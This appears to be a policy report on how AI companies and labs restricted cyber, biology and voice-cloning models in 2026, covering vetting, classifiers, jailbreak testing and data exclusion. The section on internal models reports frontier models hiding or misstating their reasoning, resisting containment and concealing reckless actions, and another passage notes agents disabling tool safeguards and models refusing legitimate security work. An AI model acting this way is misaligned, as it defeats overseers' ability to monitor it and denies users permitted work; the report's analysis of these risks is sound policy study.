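OpenAI took a different approach to the same problem a week later. On 14 April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI was already selling the ordinary GPT-5.4, although it rated that model's hacking ability High. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which announced the new version, gives no test scores for it. OpenAI offered the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

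In the announcement, OpenAI also argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It was expanding its wider access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and wanted to admit them through identity checks and other objective criteria, in an increasingly automated process. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but Anthropic had just published a list of partners it had picked itself. An open application process is fairer to small organisations, which are unlikely to get onto such a list. It also relies more on vetting, because criminals with convincing identity documents can apply too.

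OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public around 23 April, about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two performed similarly on at least one test. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview the institute tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a harder simulation, in three of ten attempts.

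The two models performed almost equally on the AI Security Institute's shorter tasks. Even with a tight limit on computing, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Institute staff had estimated in February that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend.

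On this evidence, the model Anthropic kept from the public was roughly as good at hacking as one OpenAI sold to everyone. The two companies could have weighed ability and safeguards in the same way and still reached different decisions, because their safeguards differed. OpenAI had begun training its models specifically against hacking misuse with GPT-5.2 and had added protections with each of the next two releases. In April it judged these safeguards sufficient for the models it was selling and expected versions of them to be sufficient for stronger ones. Anthropic was still building equivalent safeguards.

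*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published by OpenAI on 7 May 2026, shows how the help a customer could get from GPT-5.5 depended on vetting. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an already published flaw. The public version declined and offered defensive help, but the same model wrote the demonstration for a verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was now offering to some defenders of critical infrastructure, would also carry out an authorised test on a live system. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and the main difference was that its users were allowed to do more with it.

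### One model sold as two

Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement within weeks. In late May, it said it planned to release Mythos-class models to all customers soon, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, according to 9to5Mac. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small vetted group.

Both products used the same underlying model, and Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable to the withheld Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The change was in the safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a risky request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a separate version for selected biologists that would lift the biological safeguards but keep the hacking safeguards.

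Anthropic published several results to support its claim that the safeguards were strong enough. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in a set of offensive hacking tests, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. An external bug bounty, which offered rewards for breaking the safeguards, turned up no "universal jailbreak" (a way past the safeguards that works across many requests) in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of the single requests for help with attacks that one outside partner sent it, including some that used 30 publicly known evasion methods.

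However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker before the jailbreaks were widely used. It retained data from Fable 5's users, as well as vetted users, for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Its case for release therefore depended partly on detecting misuse after launch.

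Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests, though it reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as it safely could.

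Anthropic thus used the same weights for two products. The public one would not help with an attack, according to Anthropic's tests, while the one for Glasswing partners had what Anthropic called the strongest hacking ability of any model in the world. But anyone who stole the weights from either product would have Mythos 5.

US export controls interrupted access to both products later in June, but Anthropic has since restored it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to widen its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave approved organisations versions of Opus and Sonnet with reduced safeguards. In October, Anthropic adopted an application system much like the one OpenAI had argued for in April. Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access, and the old Glasswing partners have moved to a tier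 called Specialized Access.

### Google's small model

Google restricted a much smaller model. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 21 July 2026) describes a version of the fast, cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google trained further to find, confirm and repair flaws. In V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it found 55 confirmed problems. The ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 in the same number of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 were problems that neither other model found. A Google security team also used the model to find serious flaws in the company's public services within two hours, and the model wrote an exploit that worked every time.

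Google cited the technology's dual-use nature and limited the model to governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, Google's code-repair tool. It wanted these defenders to find flaws before attackers could, while limiting wider misuse. But on V8, the ordinary model found 85% as many problems as the restricted one, which suggests that the restriction held back a fairly small part of the ability.

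Google did not compare its model with the latest Claude models on one test, which used undisclosed flaws in Chrome. Popa and Flynn explained that competitors' versions after Opus 4.6 refused the tasks. The refusals are outside evidence that rivals' new safeguards blocked hacking requests. The safeguards also blocked legitimate work, since Google was looking for flaws in its own browser.

The small model's results also suggest that dangerous ability depends partly on how a model is run. CodeMender could run 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times on each CyberGym task and combine the results, and Google described its scores as competitive with those of much larger models. The AI Security Institute likewise found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A test that limits computation may therefore rate a model as safe even though an attacker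 could make it dangerous by using more.

From April to July, the restricted models compared with the nearest public ones as follows:

| Restricted model | Announced | First users | Nearest public model | Time until its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | GPT-5.5, equal on one simulated attack; then Fable 5, of the same class | About 16 days; nine weeks |
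| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4 | Already public |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 | Already public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same underlying model | Same day |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Governments and trusted partners | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Already public |

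Mythos Preview is the only model that a company announced while keeping all of its abilities from the public, including those unrelated to hacking. In every later case in the table, ordinary customers could immediately buy a closely related model, and the company restricted only the version that refused less or that it had trained further for security work. A criminal who wants that version still has to pass the vetting or get around the safeguards, so defenders may keep an advantage for longer than the last column suggests.

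### Fairwind and Gemini 4 Argon

In September Google named its restricted access the Fairwind Program. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026) reports that the program launched on 2 September with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners, over ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had at its start.

Under the terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google vets applicants by checking their security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its own security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff, must track how they use the model, and may not share or resell it. The organisation may use the model for reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised simulations of attacks, but only for defence or academic research. These rules deal with careless partners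 as well as malicious ones, since an outsider could get in with an employee's stolen password.

Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn, and Google discussed its safety in a 13 October post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes how the company assessed the model against its critical capability levels for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for harmful manipulation, with outside testers involved in each. Google also assessed the risk of losing control of the model.

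Google could not decide whether to release Argon from those assessments alone, because under its framework the decision also depends on safeguards. It therefore tested how much dangerous hacking and weapons-related content its safeguards covered and how well they withstood attempts to bypass them. The same report describes Fairwind as a form of trusted access, so Google, too, was combining safeguards for the public with separate arrangements for vetted defenders.

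### Astra and the latest Claude models

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert views and test results from the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing.

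OpenAI released Astra, by then rated Critical, on 3 September, 27 days after that first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, got the model first and that subscribers to paid ChatGPT plans would follow. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers for approved defenders that it had announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

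Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though it had crossed no written threshold for hacking. Five months later, OpenAI sold a model that had crossed OpenAI's highest such threshold, which set conditions for release but did not prohibit it.

By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 and offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. The two again shared one underlying model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It also listed 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' scores came from different tasks, so that comparison means little. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

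In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary product line, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on CyScenarioBench, scoring 67.6% without its safeguards. It also beat Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known flaws, by 81.3% to 78.3%. Anthropic's verification programme also covers Opus 5.5, so security teams must apply to use its more advanced hacking abilities. The name Mythos now marks a version that vetted customers can use with fewer safeguards, rather than a level of hacking ability that the public models lack.

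### Models that stay inside the company

Classifiers and vetting are meant to stop people from misusing a model. They are much less useful if the model itself takes harmful actions, and by late 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought this problem could keep the strongest models off the market. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

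The sources told Mills that the models had been hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it, which makes reading that reasoning a less reliable way for researchers to catch bad behaviour. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

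These are anonymous accounts of opinions, without published test results. Employees may also disagree about what "safe" requires. But the accounts have some support, because unreleased models were behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Anthropic had seen a milder form of the problem with Mythos Preview. Early internal versions of the model occasionally took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic considered the final model its best-behaved so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff give a more reliable model harder work and watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage.

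Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

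The reply is right about the main hazard. An internal-only rule keeps outside criminals from using a model unless someone steals it, but a model that staff use for research and programming can reach many of the company's most sensitive systems. Employees told Mills that they also feared executives would put profit before safety, and restricting a model to the company would leave the same executives in charge of it. Some people favour keeping such models inside the company and selling their results through products for business, science and mathematics.

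Outsiders would then need another way to learn what the models can do. Mythos Preview is a partial precedent. Anthropic published its own assessment, let METR and the research group Epoch AI test the model before launch, and gave government bodies access.

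## Biological design models

Universities build most of the publicly documented AI models made specifically for biology, and few of those models have the classifiers or vetting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rely on. Some models predict the shape of a molecule. Others design new proteins or write new DNA, and biosecurity experts worry that a malicious user could use them to make a pathogen more dangerous.

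### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. It also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the model's predictions are static, while real molecules move, and that it sometimes predicts structure where a protein has none.

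EvolutionaryScale's model ESM3 generates proteins using patterns it learned by filling in missing amino acids in hundreds of millions of protein sequences. One of its designs was a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review of such software, the protein still glowed in laboratory tests.

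Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of genetic code, much as a language model predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it can predict the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without special training for the task. The model can also write DNA sequences as long as some genomes.

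GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, is closer to a chatbot. It reasons in words about chemistry, proteins and genes, and can use scientific databases and specialised biology programs.

### How the hazard differs from a chatbot's

Someone with little training might use a chatbot to learn what to do next, or why an experiment failed. A model such as Evo 2 takes in a sequence and returns only a score or another sequence, and the user needs scientific training to make sense of the result. But a trained user might get a design that would be very hard to find by hand.

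Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) drew roughly this distinction when they set out DeepMind's position in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. They knew of no credible report of anyone trying to cause harm with a biological design model. Even a good design is only a file, and someone still has to make the molecule. Halstead, however, argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools might pose greater risks than chatbots and would probably need their own policies. Frontier safety frameworks mostly leave these tools out.

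Biological design models are hard to use without training, which gives some protection against misuse, but AI agents are now weakening that protection. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes how an agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its output for a user who could do none of this. It cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already do the early parts of this work. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into individual tools. A developer who published a model's weights in 2024, assuming that only specialists could use them, cannot withdraw them.

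### AlphaFold 3

At first, DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 only through a free website for non-commercial use. The accompanying paper in *Nature* described the method in pseudocode, which other programmers would have to turn into working software.

Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. They had consulted more than 50 experts and compared the model with what researchers already had, including a public databank of about 200,000 structures, some of them from viruses. The model could not design a new protein, and they found that it did not materially increase risk over other structure-prediction tools. This marginal-risk argument was fairly strong because the alternatives were already public.

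It did not explain why DeepMind withheld the code and weights. *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said biosecurity was among the factors the journal weighed when deciding whether to publish a paper without its code, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). But DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists. John Jumper, one of the model's senior authors, had reportedly said that its benefits to science far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. DeepMind itself said that a website balanced access for researchers with its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic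 was using the model to look for drugs.

Within days, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained to *Nature* in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that the website allowed only ten predictions a day and would not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. One of them had reviewed that paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) records that the developers published the code needed to run the model in November 2024. Academics could get the weights on request.

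AlphaFold 3 is unusually good evidence of a developer's motive for restricting a model. DeepMind's safety assessment allowed a wide release, but its business interest favoured a narrow one. DeepMind chose the narrow release, was open about why, and changed course only after scientists protested.

Isomorphic has not released AlphaFold 3's successor, a drug-design system called IsoDDE. In February 2026 it published a 27-page report saying that IsoDDE outperformed open rivals at predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal how the system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic has deals with drug companies that could be worth billions of pounds. Meanwhile, academic groups had built open models, such as MIT's Boltz-2, that came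 close to AlphaFold 3, so withholding that model's weights from companies may have mattered for only a year or two.

By July 2026 the two companies were also presenting restricted access as a biosecurity measure. In Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), they offered trusted researchers DeepMind's latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic had set up a unit to run its own system, IsoDDE, for governments and non-profit organisations during outbreaks, so that it could help them without giving up control of the system.

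### Leaving out dangerous data

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to reduce the risk by leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through a hosted service and lets academic researchers download a smaller version, which it trained without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Keeping the larger model on a hosted service also suits a business that wants to charge for its best model.

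The Arc Institute, which had no such product to protect, published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* called Evo 2 the largest fully open-source AI model to date. As a safeguard, Arc excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data but kept those that infect bacteria. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. NVIDIA, which worked with Arc on Evo 2, lists the same exclusion for the first Evo. The exclusion left a more conspicuous gap in Evo 2 because it learned from all domains of life, while the first Evo learned only from bacteria and their viruses.

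The developers then tested how well Evo 2 modelled the excluded kinds of virus and how well it predicted properties of human viruses. ScienceBlog reported that it did no better than chance on some of these tasks. The developers also tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, and described the results as "effectively random".

Excluding data from training also makes a model less useful to people fighting disease. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, point out that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, which a vaccine laboratory might want. Vetted access could have given that laboratory the model's full capabilities, but someone would have had to run the service and check applicants. Data exclusion requires little from the developer after training, and users don't have to apply for access.

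The Frontier Model Forum cautions that further training can restore at least part of an excluded ability, as does *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development. The near-chance scores therefore apply to Evo 2 as Arc published it and may not hold for versions trained further. Evo 2's developers expected biosafety to need continuing work as such models improve.

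### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI vetted customers for GPT‑Rosalind, which it at first offered only to qualified businesses in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure setting. OpenAI said it wanted to give the model to the scientists best placed to improve health while guarding against biological misuse. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

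The announcement of GPT-Rosalind reports how useful the model is but gives no result for how much it could help an attacker. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols, it beat the publicly available GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks, with its most notable gain in designing the materials used to copy pieces of DNA. OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new ones. Picking the best of ten raises the model's scores somewhat, but a laboratory could also make several attempts and use the best.

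These results suggest that the restricted model has a real but uneven advantage over the public one, as with several of the hacking models that companies restricted in 2026. OpenAI restricted the model with stronger reasoning, but it gave everyone a free plug-in that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. The Frontier Model Forum, however, is concerned about what a capable model can do with such tools.

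OpenAI has since made the restricted model more capable and easier to get. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes an update that added GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use skills. In September OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices taking effect in October. It also started Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers and government partners working on pandemic preparedness.

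| Model | What it does | Who can use it | Main limit on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures and interactions | Anyone through a hosted service; academics can request the weights | Cannot design molecules |
| ESM3 | Generates proteins | Customers of a hosted service; academics can download a smaller version | Oversight of the hosted service; filtered data in the open version |
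| Evo 2 | Predicts the effects of mutations and writes DNA | Anyone, including the weights | Training data without viruses of eukaryotes |
| GPT-Rosalind | Reasons about biology and operates tools | Vetted organisations | Vetting and controls on users |

These terms do not depend simply on what a model can do. AlphaFold 3 cannot design anything, yet its weights come with tighter conditions than those of Evo 2, which can write genome-scale DNA. The data left out of Evo 2's training explains some of the difference. The rest probably has more to do with the developers' interests, since Arc wanted other scientists to build on its work and DeepMind had a drug business to protect.

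### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI found 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including general language models from the leading companies. Only 3.2%, or about 38, had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among the leading language models and 1.4% among the rest. By those percentages, about 21 of the 38 were language models and roughly 17 were specialised models, out of more than 1,170 specialised models in total. About six of the 17 used filtered training data, as Evo 2 did, and only one screened requests or outputs while in use.

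Epoch used a language model to extract most of this information from papers, though its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. Epoch may have missed safeguards that developers never wrote down, and it knows little about what drug companies keep in-house. It did not assess whether any safeguard worked. Epoch removed the details of safeguards from its public database, and people with a legitimate interest must ask for them.

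The low figure matters little for models that are harmless, as many are. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an earlier index in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for their potential for misuse. They rated 13 Red, the level of high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that the tools needed a closer look. The remaining 29 fell into neither group. Because RAND chose advanced tools, the proportion of high-concern tools among all biological models is probably lower. The two surveys also used different samples, so combining them does not show how many of the Red tools have safeguards.

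Epoch also found that developers of only 3% of the models reported either a formal risk assessment or a test of dangerous ability before release, and most of those models were again the large language models. Developers therefore cannot have based many of the other release decisions on measured danger. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, says that researchers now have several tests of the biological risks of general models but still lack basic measurements of what specialised ones can do.

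### Why academic groups publish

Academic groups share their models less consistently than their reputation for openness suggests. In Epoch's survey, 58% of models came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% came with weights. Still, developers offered only 3.8% solely through an API, the arrangement AI companies rely on for their strongest models.

Scientists share their data and tools partly because most journals and many funders expect it, so that reviewers can check results and other researchers can build on the work. At least 58 of the models Epoch found were adaptations of one open protein model, ESM-2, and Wankowicz and colleagues credited the open code of AlphaFold 2 with leading to new methods for designing proteins.

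A university laboratory also gains little from restricting a model. It would have to pay for computers to host the model and staff to check applicants, even after the students who built it had left. An AI company already has hosting, security staff and paying customers. Its chatbot also reaches millions of people with no scientific training, who are the main concern in the companies' biological thresholds.

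The case for more restriction is that release is permanent and that the spread of AI agents weakens the academic argument that only trained people can use these models. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reported that a RAND study listed protecting biological tools and datasets among nine measures against AI-assisted attacks. Frontier AI companies have their own reasons to favour controls on other people's tools, but RAND and several biosecurity groups, which do not sell chatbots, have reached similar conclusions.

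Defenders of openness can reply that restricting a model also shuts out people who would use it to make the world safer. Trump and colleagues, who favour temporary restrictions, warn that a pause before release can become a "moat" that protects the developer's business. They also ask who counts as a trusted defender. Work on outbreaks is spread across hospitals, public-health laboratories and universities in many countries, and a company choosing partners might overlook most of them.

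### Proposals for managed access

Some biosecurity researchers want developers to match access to risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposes four risk levels. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. At the second, users would need a verifiable link to a relevant institution or group. The third would also require an identity check and a reason for using the model, and the fourth would require evidence of a specific project. A developer that withheld the weights and offered the model through a monitored API could apply the checks for the next level down.

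The level depends on how far someone could misuse the model. Carter and Butchello would also rate a model higher if it had learned from new experimental data, could produce designs unlike anything in nature, or worked across many kinds of organism. Judging by their examples, AlphaFold 3 seems to belong at the lowest level, so DeepMind's terms were stricter than the proposal would require. Evo 2 resembles their example for the second level, a broad model trained on diverse genomes, though the lack of viral data in its training set might lower its rating. If it belongs at the second level, then under the proposal Arc should have checked who was downloading the weights. These placements are rough because each example is only a sentence long and Carter and Butchello expect developers to use judgement.

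They argue that an API can also widen access, because many biologists could not run the software themselves. But checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour established, wealthy institutions. One interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

Trump and colleagues are more concerned with how a restriction ends. They want a developer that holds back a biological model to name the tested ability that caused concern and state in advance what evidence would permit release, such as a completed audit or an update to how DNA suppliers screen orders. They think restrictions may need to last months for biology, compared with weeks for software. OpenAI has published criteria for who may have GPT-Rosalind, but its announcement includes no test for when the restriction would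 end.

Journals could make managed access easier, and at least one has accepted it. *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers on weaknesses in DNA screening, and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS helped set up tiered access to the study's sensitive data and tools. Smaller groups would need someone else to bear the cost, so Carter and Butchello suggest that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access responsibly.

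## Voice, image and video generators

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of someone speaking and a written text, and produces audio that sounds like that person reading the text. Such models are an unusually direct test of whether developers treat similar abilities alike. In 2023 and 2024, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced a voice-cloning model but withheld it or limited access because of concern about impersonation. In the same years, start-ups sold voice cloning to anyone with an account, and programmers released free tools for it.

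### Three voice models held back

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample and worked in six languages. Meta reported that Voicebox's speech was more intelligible than that of VALL-E, an earlier Microsoft model (errors in 1.9% of words, compared with 5.9%), and more similar to the original speaker (a score of 0.681, compared with 0.580). Meta kept the model and code private, citing "the potential risks of misuse", but published a paper describing its method. The paper also described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech, though it might not detect clones made with another company's model.

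Microsoft's VALL-E 2 followed in 2024. On two standard collections of recordings, its speech scored at least as well as the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. On its *VALL-E Family* page, Microsoft calls it purely a research project, with no plans to turn it into a product or widen public access, and warns that people could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. The company thought any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model for detecting synthetic speech.

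OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. The model could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI said it would preview the model but not release it widely, and noted that the risks were especially serious in an election year. A few partners could use it, for example to translate videos or to give a voice to people who could not speak. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also said that any company releasing such a model broadly should check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices and use a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

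The public was already using Voice Engine by then. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a speech service for developers since November 2023. Professional actors had recorded the 15-second samples behind the service's six preset voices. OpenAI therefore restricted the choice of whose voice to copy but sold the model's other abilities. Anthropic later did something similar when it sold one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

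The three companies based their decisions on how people might misuse voice models that plainly worked. None of them named a level of realism above which it would withhold a model.

### The same ability on sale

ElevenLabs, a start-up, released a public test version of its voice-cloning service in January 2023. Within days, users of the forum 4chan seem to have used it to make imitations of Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and Emma Watson say racist and other abusive things, Vice reported. Other clips had Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and President Biden sending troops to Ukraine, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. ElevenLabs said that free, anonymous accounts were responsible. It kept selling voice cloning but planned to limit it to paying customers, add identity checks and release a tool that anyone could use to confirm that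 a clip came from its service.

By the time OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, several start-ups were selling voice cloning, some of them to the general public (Fortune, 2024). There were also free alternatives. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of such software, lists cloning tools published in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024. *ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025), a benchmark for voice-cloning models, notes a growing number of open alternatives to VALL-E and Voicebox.

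The ElevenLabs clips from early 2023 were good enough to cause trouble, though Microsoft's model may well have been more convincing. A difference in quality could in principle justify different decisions, but a fraudster phoning a frightened relative doesn't need speech that matches a studio recording.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six services it assessed failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only that the testers tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy an employee's voice. According to NBC Miami, Resemble AI required a live recording,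 but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement, which an impostor could fake by first cloning the voice with another service.

Descript's problem shows why one company's caution has limited value in this field, because a consent check assumes that the speaker is real and any service with weaker checks can supply a fake voice. However, Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could clone a voice, so its results do not show how often these companies' customers commit fraud.

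### Where the withheld models stand in 2026

All three companies now offer some form of voice cloning, though none has published the weights of the model it originally withheld.

| Company | Model withheld or limited | What it offered by 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Voicebox | Dubbing of creators' videos in their own voices | The tool copies the voice in the user's own video |
| Microsoft | VALL-E 2 | Cloning from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, with MAI-Voice-2 | Application for access and recorded consent |
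| OpenAI | Voice Engine | Custom voices made from recordings | Eligible customers only, and recorded consent |

OpenAI widened access gradually. More than a year after the preview, BGR found that Voice Engine was still limited to a short list of partners. In December 2025 OpenAI announced wider access to a product called Custom Voices but kept it restricted to eligible customers "to ensure safe use" (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). By October 2026, customers had to apply through OpenAI's sales team, and an organisation could create at most 20 voices from recordings. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, the speaker must read out a set sentence giving consent, and the service rejects a sample whose voice does not match the consent recording. Any API customer can create a new voice from a written description, but OpenAI forbids asking for an imitation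 of a named person.

This arrangement meets the first of OpenAI's 2024 conditions, the check on the speaker's consent. The instructions don't mention the second, a list of prominent voices to block. They also don't mention Voice Engine, so an outsider cannot tell whether customers are using that model or a successor. Still, OpenAI said in advance which safeguards would make cloning acceptable and then built at least some of them, which is more than most developers of voice models have done.

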